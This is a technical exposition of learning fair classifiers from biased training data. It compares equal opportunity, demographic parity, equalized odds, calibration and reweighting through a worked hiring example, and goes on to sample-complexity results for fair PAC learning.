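For example, a rule for group B could reject a fifth of the people whom h* accepts (4 recorded positives and 5 negatives) and accept four fifths of those whom h* rejects (4 recorded positives and 80 negatives). Like h*, this rule accepts 20 of B's 25 recorded positives, so it satisfies equal opportunity just as well. But it makes 105 errors in B, compared with 30 for h*. Switching back to h* therefore removes 75 errors without changing the acceptance rate among recorded positives.

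The general step works in the same way. Suppose a rule accepts some people whom h* rejects, and we undo this for a share Δ of group B's original population. To keep the acceptance rate among positives fixed, we must also restore a share Δη/(1 − η) of the people whom h* accepts and the rule rejects. The net change in recorded errors is proportional to

Δβ_NEG[η²/(1 − η) − (1 − η)],

which is negative because η is below one half. We can continue until one of the two kinds of difference disappears. The same procedure works in group A.

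Each group's rule now differs from h* in at most one direction, and equal opportunity forces the direction and the amount to be the same in both groups, which leaves two families of rules. One rejects a share s of the people whom h* accepts, and in the example it makes 180 + 220s errors. The other accepts a share s of the people whom h* rejects, and it makes 180 + 320s errors. Both counts are linear in s, so each is lowest at s = 0, which is h*, or at s = 1, which rejects everyone in the first family and accepts everyone in the second. The two inequalities are exactly the conditions under which h* makes fewer errors than either of those alternatives.

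Blum and Stangl note that the intermediate rules in this argument need not belong to the hypothesis class. The argument still holds because h* belongs to the class and beats every rule satisfying equal opportunity, inside the class or outside it. The failure cases, however, require the class to contain the rule that rejects (or accepts) everyone. If it doesn't, the constraint might still lead back to h* even when an inequality fails.

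Sharma and Deshpande prove the theorem differently, and show that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when the learner may use any rule. They start from the fact that the most accurate rule under equal opportunity accepts people whose chance of a positive label exceeds their group's threshold. The bias lowers these chances in B but keeps people in the same order. In the 900-record file, the chance of a positive label in B is 44% (20 of 45) for the people whom h* accepts and 5% (5 of 105) for those whom it rejects. An unconstrained learner uses a threshold of 50% and so rejects everyone in B. Under the constraint, thresholds of, for example, 56% in A and 20% in B reproduce h*. B's threshold moves much further than A's because B has only 25 recorded positives, so accepting one more of them raises B's rate by 4 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 for one more in A.

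### When group A cannot outweigh the bias

The pooling argument works only if group A is large enough, and its label noise low enough, to outweigh the bias in B's data. Suppose the groups are equal in size (r = 0.5), the best rule, h*, is wrong 40% of the time, and 90% of B's positives are missing (β_POS = 0.1). Of 1,000 applicants, 775 remain in the training data. In A, h* makes 200 errors and rejecting everyone makes 250. In B, h* makes 110 recorded errors and rejecting everyone makes only 25. The learner therefore rejects everyone, which makes 275 errors in total, compared with 310 for h*.

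Here the constraint increases the number of errors on the real applicants from 450 to 500, because it leads the learner to reject everyone. An unconstrained learner would have rejected everyone in B but kept the best rule for A.

The failure reverses if nine in ten of B's unqualified people are missing instead and all its qualified people are present. Accepting everyone then makes 275 recorded errors, fewer than the 310 that h* again makes.

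Even in this difficult population, equal opportunity helps when the bias is milder. An unconstrained learner needs at least two thirds of B's positives to remain in the training data, whereas equal opportunity needs only a third. Blum and Stangl also give combinations of r and η for which equal opportunity recovers the right classifier however strong the bias is, provided that some positives and some negatives remain. This holds if B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, or if B is at most a third and η is below 1/4. When the only bias is missing positives, it holds if B is less than half the population and η is below 1/3.

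Many practical cases could fall within these limits, since disadvantaged groups are often minorities. The limit on η is harder to judge. An employer can use group A's records to estimate how often the best rule errs, but the theorem also requires the error rate to be the same in group B, where the labels are unreliable.

### Demographic parity

In the 900-record file, h* accepts half of group A but only 45 of the 150 recorded members of B, or 30%. It therefore violates demographic parity on the biased data, and the learner discards it. This happens even if h* is perfect: in Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified people are missing, so a perfect rule accepts half of A but only a third of B's recorded members.

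If the hypothesis class is rich enough, the best rule under parity in the 900-record file follows h* in A. In B, it accepts everyone h* accepts plus about 29% of those h* rejects, just enough to bring B's recorded acceptance rate up to 50%. This outcome is much better for the real applicants than rejecting all of B, though the rule does not recover h*.

Blum and Stangl are mistaken in concluding that demographic parity is also inadequate under label bias. Label bias removes no one from the data, and parity ignores labels, so h* still accepts half of each group and satisfies the constraint. If 40% of B's positives have the wrong label, h* makes 230 errors against the recorded labels, compared with 450 for rejecting everyone and 550 for accepting everyone. With label bias alone, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for recovery under demographic parity reduces to the condition for equal opportunity.

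The condition is less reliable when people are missing from the data, because the proof assumes the bias doesn't change each group's acceptance rates. The 900-record file meets the condition, yet h* fails parity on it. If the employer kept a list of everyone who applied, including people with no labeled record, the learner could check parity on the full list and count errors on the 900 records. Then h* would satisfy the constraint and have the fewest errors.

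### Equalized odds and calibration

Equalized odds adds to equal opportunity the requirement that a classifier accept people with negative labels at the same rate in both groups. If B's positives are missing from the training data, B's negatives are unaffected, and h* accepts 20% of the negatives in each group (75 of 375 in A and 25 of 125 in B), so it satisfies equalized odds. Every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so if h* has the fewest errors under equal opportunity, it also has the fewest under equalized odds.

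Under label bias, however, some of B's recorded negatives are actually qualified, and h* accepts most of them. With a flip rate of 40%, h* accepts 65 of B's 175 recorded negatives (37%), compared with 20% of A's. The learner discards h* because it appears to favour unqualified members of B.

If the hypothesis class is rich enough, the best rule under equalized odds follows h* in group B and makes group A's decisions worse. It must reject about 6% of the people in A whom h* accepts and accept about 23% of those whom h* rejects, so that A's error rates match the false error rates recorded for B. Errors in A rise from 150 to about 214, even though A's records were accurate.

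Blum and Stangl also consider calibration, which requires the share of people with positive labels to be equal across groups, both among those the rule accepts and among those it rejects. In the 900-record file, 80% of the people h* accepts in A have positive labels, compared with 44% in B. Any amount of missing positives creates such a difference, so h* always fails this constraint.

With these records, requiring calibration is much worse than imposing no constraint, though an employer might regard it as a harmless minimum standard. Half of A's labels are positive, so however a classifier splits A, either the people it accepts or the people it rejects must be at least 50% positive. No classifier can match that share in B, because even the people h* accepts there are only 44% positive. The only way to satisfy calibration is to give everyone in A one decision and everyone in B the other, because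 then neither decision has shares to compare across the groups. The learner accepts all of A and rejects all of B, which is wrong for half of the real applicants.

### Re-weighting the records

The employer can give more weight to mistakes on B's recorded positives instead of adding a constraint. If β_POS is known to be 0.2, each of these mistakes should count 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 20 positives whom h* accepts then count as 100 and the 5 whom it rejects count as 25, as in the full population. Ordinary ERM on the weighted records returns h*.

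This works for any group sizes and any η below one half. It also works in the case where equal opportunity led the learner to reject everyone, where a weight of 10 restores the original counts. But the employer has to know the weight. Blum and Stangl again get it by comparing the groups. They divide A's ratio of positives to negatives by B's recorded ratio, which for the 900-record file gives (375/375) ÷ (25/125) = 5.

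For label bias with a flip rate of 40%, the same formula gives (375/375) ÷ (75/175), or about 2.33. The weighted count in B is 140 positives to 65 negatives among the people h* accepts, and 35 to 110 among those it rejects. The majority label matches h*'s decision in both groups, which is enough for ERM, even though the proportions aren't the true ones. Any weight between about 1.08 and 7.33 would have worked, so the employer's estimate can be fairly far off.

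Jiang and Nachum's weighting method has a related limitation. They prove that suitable weights make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a different distribution of features. Some kinds of applicants therefore count for more than their share of the population, and others for less.

Matching the base rates can fail when people are missing and labels are wrong at the same time. In the earlier example, where B has 30 recorded positives and 90 recorded negatives, the two kinds of bias leave the recorded positive rate unchanged. The formula therefore gives a weight of 1, and h* still ties with rejecting everyone in B under ERM. With slightly more bias, rejecting everyone in B would have the lower training error. Equal opportunity still works here. If A has 720 members and the same base rate of 25%, rejecting everyone in both groups makes 210 errors, while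 h* makes 30.

The formula goes wrong because it chooses the weight from the recorded positive rate alone, and one number can't determine three unknown bias parameters. An employer who knew all three could do better. With ν = 0.5, each recorded positive implies one more hidden among the negatives, so 30 of the 90 recorded negatives are really positives. Each of the other 60 counts as three people, because two thirds of the unqualified are missing. This gives the true numbers, 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people, and the same calculation can correct the error count of any rule.

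*Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (Diana and Tolbert, 2023) estimates the weights for missing positives without assuming equal base rates, by combining the large biased dataset with a small unbiased one. One possible source of unbiased data is the City University of New York's open-admissions programme in the 1970s, which promised every high school graduate a place. Its records could include people whom the usual admissions process would have filtered out.

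Diana and Tolbert's method also allows people to belong to several disadvantaged groups. Ten overlapping groups have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to estimate a separate survival rate for each from a small sample. Diana and Tolbert assume that group memberships are independent, both in the whole population and among the qualified, so they can estimate one survival rate per group instead. This assumption may be reasonable for sex and race, but it is less plausible for race and neighborhood.

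The table shows which methods recover h* under Blum and Stangl's assumptions about the population. The entry for demographic parity under label bias follows Sharma and Deshpande.

| Method | B's positives missing | B's positives mislabeled | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Only if β_POS > η/(1 − η) | Only if ν < (1 − 2η)/(2(1 − η)) | Only if the majorities within B survive |
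| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the first inequality holds | Yes, if the first inequality holds | Yes, if both inequalities hold |
| Equalized odds | Yes, if the first inequality holds | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, if the first inequality holds | No, unless β_POS = β_NEG |
| Calibration | No | No | No |
| Weights that match A's base rate | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Equal opportunity is the safest choice for an employer who suspects these kinds of bias but can't tell which is present. An employer who knows the bias parameters should consider reweighting the training data, especially if group B is large or the best rule is often wrong.

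### Is the improvement real, and does it survive with limited data?

A fairness constraint can appear to improve accuracy only because it is compared with a badly trained model. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show how this can happen when each group's records are accurate but the group shares are wrong. For example, a minority might supply 10% of a hospital's training data but make up 30% of the patients on whom the model will be used. An ordinary learner then gives the minority too little weight. A fairness constraint can partly compensate and so reduce errors, but correcting the group shares directly would do at least as well. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend correcting the shares before measuring how a constraint affects accuracy.

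The gain in the 900-record example passes this check. Group B makes up 25% of the population but only 17% of the file, and weighting all its records by 5/3 would restore its share. But B would still have five negatives for every positive, so the learner would still reject the whole group. The constraint fixes a problem within B that correcting the group shares cannot. Weighting B's positives by 5 would fix it too, so equal opportunity has the advantage of requiring less knowledge than weighting, but it doesn't give a more accurate rule.

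With limited data, large weights also make the result depend heavily on a few records. Asiaee and Aryan find that, to minimise their bound on the expected error, a group's weight should lie somewhere between its share of the training data and its share of the target population:

weight = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share.

γ is between 0 and 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the samples from both groups grow. If γ were 0.25, the hospital's minority should receive 25% of the total weight rather than the full 30%. The formula doesn't cover missing positives, but giving 25 people a weight of 5 each raises the same concern.

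Fairness constraints also need plenty of training data to recover the best rule. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with B as 20% of the population, η = 0.4 and positives missing from B. They trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under equalized odds, which the theory predicts will recover the best rule at every level of this bias. On unbiased test data, the trained model and the best rule made the same decision in 84% of cases with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of bias. With 300 records and nine in ten of B's positives missing, the model agreed with the best rule on only about 64% of B's test cases.

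The simulation was a demanding test because even its best rule is wrong 40% of the time. The left side of the first inequality is between 0.08 and 0.2 in the simulation, compared with 0.44 in the 900-record example, so h* outperforms the other classifiers by a much smaller margin. The 900-record example should therefore need less data, but 25 recorded positives are still too few to expect reliable recovery.

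Akpinar and colleagues also found that with 3,000 records the unconstrained model was closer to the best rule whenever 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. The theory explains this result, because with η = 0.4 an unconstrained learner goes wrong only when more than a third of B's positives are missing. Below that level there is no mistake for the constraint to correct, and estimating and equalising rates from a small sample of group B introduces new errors.

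## When the noise, the base rates or the class of rules are less convenient

The guarantee for equal opportunity assumes that the best rule, h*, is equally likely to be wrong about every person, that the groups are equally qualified, and that h* is compared with every possible rule. Real applicants include clear cases and borderline ones, and the share who are qualified often differs between groups. Sharma and Deshpande extend the guarantee beyond these assumptions, though some of their extensions are more convincing than others.

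### How bias changes one person's chance

Take all the members of group B who share the same features, and let q be the fraction of them who are qualified. After people go missing, a fraction β_POS·q of the original set remains as qualified people and β_NEG(1 − q) remains as unqualified people. Of the remaining qualified people, a fraction 1 − ν keep their positive label. The share with a positive record is therefore

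q′ = (1 − ν)β_POS·q / (β_POS·q + β_NEG(1 − q)).

Dividing top and bottom by β_POS, and writing c for β_NEG/β_POS, gives

q′ = (1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c).

For the 900-record file, where ν = 0 and c = 5, this turns true chances of 80% and 20% into the 44% and 5% seen earlier.

The other common bias models also turn q into a ratio of two linear functions, (Pq + Q)/(Rq + S). This ratio rises with q because its denominator is positive and PS − QR = (1 − ν)c > 0. The bias therefore never reorders people within a group, so a cutoff on the recorded chance selects the same people as some cutoff on the true chance.

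Each group gets its own cutoff under equal opportunity because the constraint works like a price. The learner behaves as if it earned a bonus for each recorded positive it accepts in B and paid a fee for each one it accepts in A. If λ sets the price, and n_A and n_B are the groups' recorded positives as fractions of the original population, the learner accepts people with

q′ ≥ 1/(2 − λ/n_A) in group A and q′ ≥ 1/(2 + λ/n_B) in group B.

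In the example, n_A is 0.375 and n_B is 0.025. Setting λ = 0.075 gives the cutoffs mentioned earlier, 56% in A and 20% in B. Converted back to true chances, B's cutoff is also 56%, so the constraint exactly undoes the bias at this λ. Any λ between about 0.006 and 0.281 produces h*, because it puts both true cutoffs between 20% and 80%, and no applicant's true chance is in that range.

If h* satisfies equal opportunity, one Lagrange multiplier is enough to prove recovery, provided h* minimizes recorded errors plus the multiplier times the signed gap in equal opportunity between the groups. That gap is zero for every rule that satisfies equal opportunity, so no such rule can make fewer recorded errors than h*. The two inequalities in Blum and Stangl's theorem are the conditions for such a multiplier to exist.

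### Clear cases and borderline cases

Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the chance that h* is wrong varies from person to person but never exceeds η. Nobody's true chance then lies between η and 1 − η, so the argument about cutoffs still works, and Sharma and Deshpande prove that the same two inequalities are sufficient. For the 900-record file, they hold whenever η is below 0.444, so h* could have almost a 44% chance of being wrong about some applicants. Unlike with uniform noise, the inequalities can be stricter than necessary, because η describes only the people h* is most likely to get wrong.

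The theorem also needs h* to satisfy equal opportunity. Equal acceptance shares and equal base rates don't guarantee this, although Sharma and Deshpande infer it from them. Suppose h* errs on 20% of people in A but only 12% in B. It accepts 125 members of B, of whom 110 are qualified, and rejects 125, of whom 15 are qualified. Both groups have a base rate and an acceptance share of 50%, but h* accepts 88% of the qualified people in B and 80% in A. Even on clean data, an equal opportunity learner discards h* and turns away enough qualified members of B to add about nine errors. The theorem therefore also needs to assume that the people h* accepts are, on average, equally likely to be qualified in each group.

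Demographic parity would keep h* in this case, since h* accepts half of each group. With uniform noise and label bias alone, parity recovers h* under the same condition as equal opportunity, but λ changes the cutoffs differently. It raises A's cutoff by a fixed λ/(2(1 − r)) and lowers B's by a fixed λ/(2r). In the running example with 40% of B's positives mislabeled, λ = 0.05 gives cutoffs of 53% in A and 40% in B. The members of B whom h* accepts have a 48% chance of being recorded as positive, so they pass.

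### Letting the classifier abstain

Many populations have people at every level of chance, so there is no gap for the cutoffs to fall into. Sharma and Deshpande create one by comparing the learner with a rule that may abstain, for instance by passing an application to a human reviewer. Each abstention counts as k errors. Accepting a person with chance q is wrong with probability 1 − q, and rejecting them is wrong with probability q. The best abstaining rule therefore accepts people whose chance is at least 1 − k, rejects those whose chance is at most k, and abstains on the rest.

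Their theorem then states that if this rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the two inequalities hold with k in place of η, an ordinary equal opportunity learner trained on the biased data will make the same decision as the rule for each of those people. This would cover any distribution, but the proof assumes that nobody falls in the middle band. In that case the rule never abstains, and the theorem adds nothing to the result for bounded noise.

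The claim can fail when there are people in the band. In this example, group A is as before, k = 0.2, and four in five of B's positives go missing. In B, 85 people have an 80% chance of being qualified, 85 have a 20% chance, and the 80 in the band have a 25% chance. The abstaining rule accepts 80% of the qualified people it decides on in each group (68 of 85 in B). But an ordinary rule's acceptance rate also includes the 20 qualified people in the band, so accepting only the top 85 people in B reaches 68 of 105 qualified people, or 65%. On the biased records, closing the gap by accepting more people in B adds more errors than closing it by rejecting people in A, so the learner rejects about 71 of the 375 people in A whom the abstaining rule accepts.

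### When the learner can't use every rule

The cutoff argument also assumes that the learner may use any rule, but real hypothesis classes are limited. For an arbitrary class, Sharma and Deshpande assume that h* is ε-robust, meaning that it remains the most accurate rule in the class after any order-preserving change of the true chances from q to (Pq + Q)/(Rq + 1), where P is within ε of 1 and Q and R are within ε of 0. The change may differ between the two groups.

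Under label bias alone, equal opportunity then recovers h* if the flip rate ν is at most ε/r, which is 20% when r = 0.25 and ε = 0.05. When people are missing from the file, the theorem also requires β_POS to be within a fraction ε of β_NEG. This excludes the 900-record file, where the ratio is 0.2. The proof also assumes that missing records leave the mix of features in the file unchanged, but they do change it, so the theorem is safer to apply to label bias alone.

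Robustness is a strong assumption. At ε = 0.05, the permitted changes can move the boundary between accepting and rejecting to any true chance from about 42% to 59%. If the class contains every rule, h* is robust only if no applicants fall in that range. If the class consists of test-score cutoffs and there are applicants at every level of chance, h* is not robust for any positive ε, because the slightest change moves the best cutoff. Robustness is more plausible for a coarse class. If an employer is choosing between three fixed scoring sheets, one may be so clearly the best that small changes wouldn't alter the choice. But the employer can't confirm this from B's biased records, because robustness is a property of the true distribution.

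### Unequal base rates

The assumption of equal base rates matters even when the data are clean. Suppose h* accepts 50% of group A but only 30% of group B, and in both groups it is wrong about 20% of the people it accepts and 20% of those it rejects. Of 250 people in B, it accepts 75, of whom 60 are qualified, and rejects 175, of whom 35 are qualified. Equal opportunity rules out h* because it accepts 60 of the 95 qualified people in B, or 63%, compared with 80% in A.

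On clean data, the constrained learner rejects about 79 of the people in A whom h* accepts, which raises total errors from 200 to 247. (Accepting 80 more people in B instead would raise them to 248.) If four in five of B's positives are missing, the constrained learner still makes 247 errors on the real applicants, while an unconstrained learner rejects all of B and makes 245. The constraint no longer improves accuracy, so an employer who cares only about errors has no reason to adopt it. But it does change who gets hired. The constrained learner accepts 63% of the qualified people in each group, while the unconstrained learner accepts 80% in A and none in B.

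Re-weighting works better here. Matching A's base rate gives B's recorded positives a weight of 8.2 instead of the correct 5, but the learner still returns h*, as it would for any weight between 1.25 and 20.

Strictly speaking, recovery needs h* to have equal true positive rates, and groups with different base rates can have these by coincidence. If only 15 of the 175 rejected members of B were qualified, h* would accept 60 of 75, or 80%, with a base rate of 30%. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) considers a single score that follows a normal distribution within each group and label. It shows that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity at every relative weighting of the two kinds of error only if the odds of being qualified are the same in both groups and the scores meet two conditions on their spacing and spread. At one particular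 weighting, such as counting all errors equally, the true positive rates can still match by coincidence.

### Allowing a gap

In practice, an employer might allow a gap of a few percentage points, and the best rule still uses shifted cutoffs. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the cutoff on the true chance as 1/2 + λw/2, where λ depends on the allowed gap and w on the person's features and group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this form to several sensitive features. Its shift depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group, so the rule also works for classifiers that don't take group membership as an input.

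These results describe the best rule for a given distribution and don't guarantee recovery from a biased one. In the 900-record file, for example, a learner allowed a gap of 5 percentage points uses the full gap and rejects about 8 of the 125 members of B whom h* accepts. This does a little damage, adding about five real errors.

When base rates are unequal, allowing a gap can help. In the example with acceptance shares of 50% and 30%, h* has a gap of 16.8 points, and a learner allowed exactly that gap recovers h* even when four in five of B's positives are missing. But the employer would have to know the gap of h* before finding h*.

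### Wrong proportions

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study training data in which the groups appear in the wrong proportions but every rule's error rate within each group is unchanged. They first consider a constraint that equalises the groups' error rates. Suppose an unconstrained learner errs on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the constrained learner errs on 22% of both. The constraint then reduces total errors only if the majority makes up less than 40% of the population on which the classifier will be used.

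The constraint is much more useful if the best rule for that population is equally accurate in both groups. Such a rule has the same overall error for any mix of groups, so the constraint recovers it no matter how wrong the proportions are.

Equalized odds works similarly. It requires both groups to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate, so a rule's total error depends on the data only through the overall share of positives. The constraint cancels any distortion in which group the positives come from, but not a change in their overall share, so h* has to be accurate enough to remain the best rule despite such a change. A theorem by Maity and colleagues makes this division precise and gives a necessary and sufficient condition in their setting. In the 900-record file, the overall share of positives falls from 50% to 44%. Since h* has false negative and false positive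 rates of 20%, it beats rejecting everyone as long as the share stays above 20%.

Maity and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They trained classifiers on the original data and tested them on a sample rebalanced to represent four race and gender groups equally. Over 100 repetitions, a classifier under a tight equalized odds constraint averaged 65.2% accuracy on the rebalanced sample, compared with 63.4% under a loose one. On test data with the original proportions, the tight constraint gave lower accuracy, 66.0% compared with 66.8%. The gain on the rebalanced sample is modest, and it is relevant only if that population is the one that matters. The researchers also treated the recorded labels as correct.

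### Bias that depends on features

Everything so far assumes that B's qualified people go missing, or receive wrong labels, at random. Suppose h* accepts applicants with a top grade, and only qualified people with top grades go missing from B, because they have better offers. If 80% of them are missing, B's file contains 20 qualified people with top grades and 25 without. On this file h* accepts only 44% of B's recorded positives, so it fails the equal opportunity constraint. To raise that share, the learner also accepts 80 members of B without top grades. It makes 248 errors on the real applicants, still fewer than the 275 it would make by rejecting all of B.

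If 95% are missing, the bias reverses the applicants' ranking. The recorded chance of being qualified is 17% for members of B with top grades and 20% for the others. A learner allowed to use any rule rejects everyone in B with a top grade and accepts almost everyone without one. It makes 347 errors, far more than it would with no constraint.

A finer constraint can fix this. The framework of Maity and colleagues allows the fairness condition to apply separately within each value of a chosen attribute, which need not be the label. If the employer requires equal opportunity separately among applicants with and without top grades, h* satisfies the constraint again, and A's larger numbers lead to the correct decision in both cases. This works only if the employer knows which feature drove the bias and has recorded it, and if h* also satisfies the finer constraint on the real population.

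### Bias that repeats

Bias can also build up. A firm might train each year's screening tool on records that the previous year's tool helped to produce, losing more of group B each time. Sharma and Deshpande model this by applying the same kind of bias t times, and derive a limit on the number of rounds after which recovery is possible:

t < log K / log(1/β_NEG), where K = (1 − 2η)(1 − r)/((1 − η)r) − η/(1 − η) + 2.

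With r = 0.25 and η = 0.2, K is 4. If each round keeps 90% of B's unqualified people, the limit is 13.2 rounds, so recovery should be impossible after more than 13 rounds.

This limit is mistaken. After any number of rounds, each qualified member of B has a positive label, has a negative label or is missing from the data, and the probabilities of these outcomes don't depend on the person's features. Many rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with different parameters. For r = 0.25 and η = 0.2, Blum and Stangl's inequalities hold for every possible single round, so equal opportunity recovers h* after 14 rounds or 40. The error comes from substituting worst-case values for the bias parameters in the proof, which can't establish that a condition is necessary.

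Other populations do have a limit. In the earlier case with equal groups and 40% errors, more than a third of B's qualified people had to remain. If each round removes 10% of those remaining and nobody else, the limit is ten rounds. In the running example, the practical problem is that the data run out. At the same rate of loss, B's 125 qualified people shrink to about 32 after 13 rounds and 5 after 30.

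### When decisions produce the next data

A firm that keeps collecting data can correct its records over time, but it usually learns how good an applicant is only by hiring them. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows that a firm that hires only applicants who score above its current cutoff will permanently overestimate the scores of both qualified and unqualified people. The paper's algorithm also hires some applicants at random from a limited range below the cutoff and uses the results to correct the firm's estimates.

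They prove that a fairness constraint slows this correction for a group if it lowers the group's cutoff, and speeds it up if it raises the cutoff. This is because the algorithm, in its simplest version, centers the range on the median score of the group's unqualified people. If the cutoff is at the 90th percentile of their scores, the range extends down to the 10th and covers 80% of them. If a constraint lowers the cutoff to the 70th percentile, the range stops at the 30th and covers only 40%, so the firm waits longer for enough informative cases. Equal opportunity often lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff and can therefore delay the correction of that group's data. Experiments on census income data and credit scores agreed with the theory.

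The proof concerns this particular algorithm, with one score and one unknown parameter for each combination of group and label. For a firm that never hires below its cutoff, the constraint can have the opposite effect. In the 900-record example, a firm using the unconstrained rule hires nobody from group B and so never discovers its mistake, while under equal opportunity it sees results for half of B's applicants.

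## Deciding what counts as learning a fair classifier, and how much data it takes

With a finite sample, even a fair rule usually looks slightly unfair. Suppose a sample contains 375 qualified people from group A and 125 from group B, and the best rule, h*, accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group's full population. It will accept exactly the same share of qualified people from both groups in fewer than 3 samples out of 100. A learner that required exact equal opportunity in the sample would therefore reject h* almost every time.

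A definition of fair learning must specify how much unfairness is allowed, how much accuracy the learner may lose, and which classifier serves as the benchmark. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the right classifier can depend on which one is used, even when the data are clean.

### Treating similar people similarly

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. Somebody has to supply a metric d(x, x′), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the job. The classifier h gives each applicant a probability of acceptance, and perfect metric fairness requires, for every pair of people,

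|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that a rule can satisfy a fairness requirement on a sample but violate it in the population. For example, a subgroup that makes up one in 10,000 of the population has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A rule that mistreats only that subgroup would then look perfectly fair on the sample.

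A learner can always play safe by giving everyone the same probability, which is perfectly fair and useless. Rothblum and Yona construct a task in which an efficient learner can do no better. Each person has a list of yes-or-no features, and the label is simply the first feature, so the task is trivial without the fairness requirement. The metric is one of two kinds:

- Every two people are at distance 1, so the metric imposes no restriction and a perfect rule is allowed.
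- Every person has one hidden counterpart, who has the opposite label and is at distance 0. A fair rule must treat the two alike, so its error is 50%.

If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, cryptography can hide the counterparts so well that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of metric, even with a full description of the metric. An efficient learner that is always perfectly fair must therefore perform about as badly under the first metric as under the second. A slow learner could succeed by checking every pair of people. Rothblum and Yona accept that these metrics are contrived, so the result rules out an efficient learner that works for every metric, but perhaps not one that works for the metrics people would actually use.

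Their solution is to tolerate some violations. A classifier is approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn at random from the population,

P(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α.

With 20 features, only about one random pair in a million consists of hidden counterparts, so the simple rule now passes under both metrics. The relaxation makes the task feasible by allowing the violations that made it hard, but it no longer protects individuals and small groups.

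The 1,000-applicant example shows how small α must be. Suppose the metric puts distance 0 between any two people whom h* accepts, whatever their group. A rule that follows h* in group A and rejects everyone in group B then violates fairness on every pair with one person h* accepts from each group. A random pair is of this kind with probability 2 × 0.375 × 0.125, or 9.4%, so setting α to 0.1 permits the rule, while 0.05 rules it out. If group B made up only 2.5% of applicants, the probability would be 1.2%, and even α = 0.05 would permit the rule.

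PACF learning ("probably approximately correct and fair") combines this condition with an accuracy guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a classifier that is approximately metric-fair on the population and has error within ε of the lowest error among rules in the class that meet a slightly stricter fairness condition. The learner doesn't have to match more accurate rules that are unfair.

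Rothblum and Yona prove that a learner with unlimited computing time can achieve this for a wide range of classes by finding the most accurate rule that is approximately fair on the sample. They describe the amount of data needed as comparable to ordinary PAC learning, but the fairness bound behind this claim grows with the product of 1/ε_α² and 1/ε_γ², where ε_α and ε_γ are the amounts by which α and γ may be worse on the population than on the sample. If both equal ε, the bound grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of the usual 1/ε².

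Their efficient algorithms for linear and logistic models have a weaker benchmark. The linear algorithm limits the average size of the violation to αγ, because counting the violating pairs is computationally awkward. This limit is enough for fairness, since if more than a share α of pairs exceeded the metric by more than γ, the average would exceed αγ. But it can also exclude rules that are fair enough, so the learner is only certain to compete with rules whose own parameters satisfy α′ + γ′ = αγ. With α = γ = 0.1, these include rules that exceed the metric by more than 0.005 in at most 0.5% of pairs.

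### Adding constraints to the PAC guarantee

Metric fairness needs a metric, and many employers would find it easier to state a limit on some rate. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, give a definition that covers such limits. The learner minimises its expected loss on one distribution, subject to constraints of the form

E[ℓᵢ(h(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ, for (x, y) drawn from Dᵢ.

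Each constraint can have its own loss ℓᵢ and distribution Dᵢ. For example, D₁ could be the qualified people in group B, with a loss of 1 for each person the classifier rejects. Setting c₁ = 0.2 then lets the classifier reject at most 20% of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a classifier that exceeds no limit by more than ε and whose error is within ε of the error of the best classifier that meets all the limits.

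Chamon and Ribeiro's main theorem is that, when the losses are bounded, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if it is PAC learnable. For a class of VC dimension d, the learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples from each distribution. This is the usual PAC rate, so in theory constraints don't make learning harder, as long as there are enough examples from every distribution.

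The proposed algorithm, constrained ERM, chooses the rule with the fewest training errors among those that meet the limits on the sample. It can fail in this exact form. Suppose the class contains only h* and the rule that accepts everyone, and the limit is again 20%. In the population, h* rejects exactly 20% of the qualified people in B, so it is allowed. In a random sample, its rejection rate for this group will exceed 20% about half the time, however large the sample is. The algorithm then chooses the rule that accepts everyone, which raises the error from 20% to 50%.

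A simple repair is to train with a limit of cᵢ + ε/2. If the sample is large enough that every measured rate is within ε/2 of its true value, h* passes the relaxed test, and any rule that passes it exceeds the true limit by at most ε. The theorem's claim about learnability therefore still holds with this small change to the algorithm. An employer with a hard legal limit of 20% would have to set the target a little lower, which might rule out h*.

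The same repair handles the sample size for exact equality, but training is harder. Practical methods penalize violations of each constraint, and the theory behind them usually requires that some classifier satisfy every constraint by some margin, which is impossible when the gap must be exactly zero. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, point out that rewriting the equality as two inequalities doesn't help unless they include a tolerance, and the tolerance can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict.

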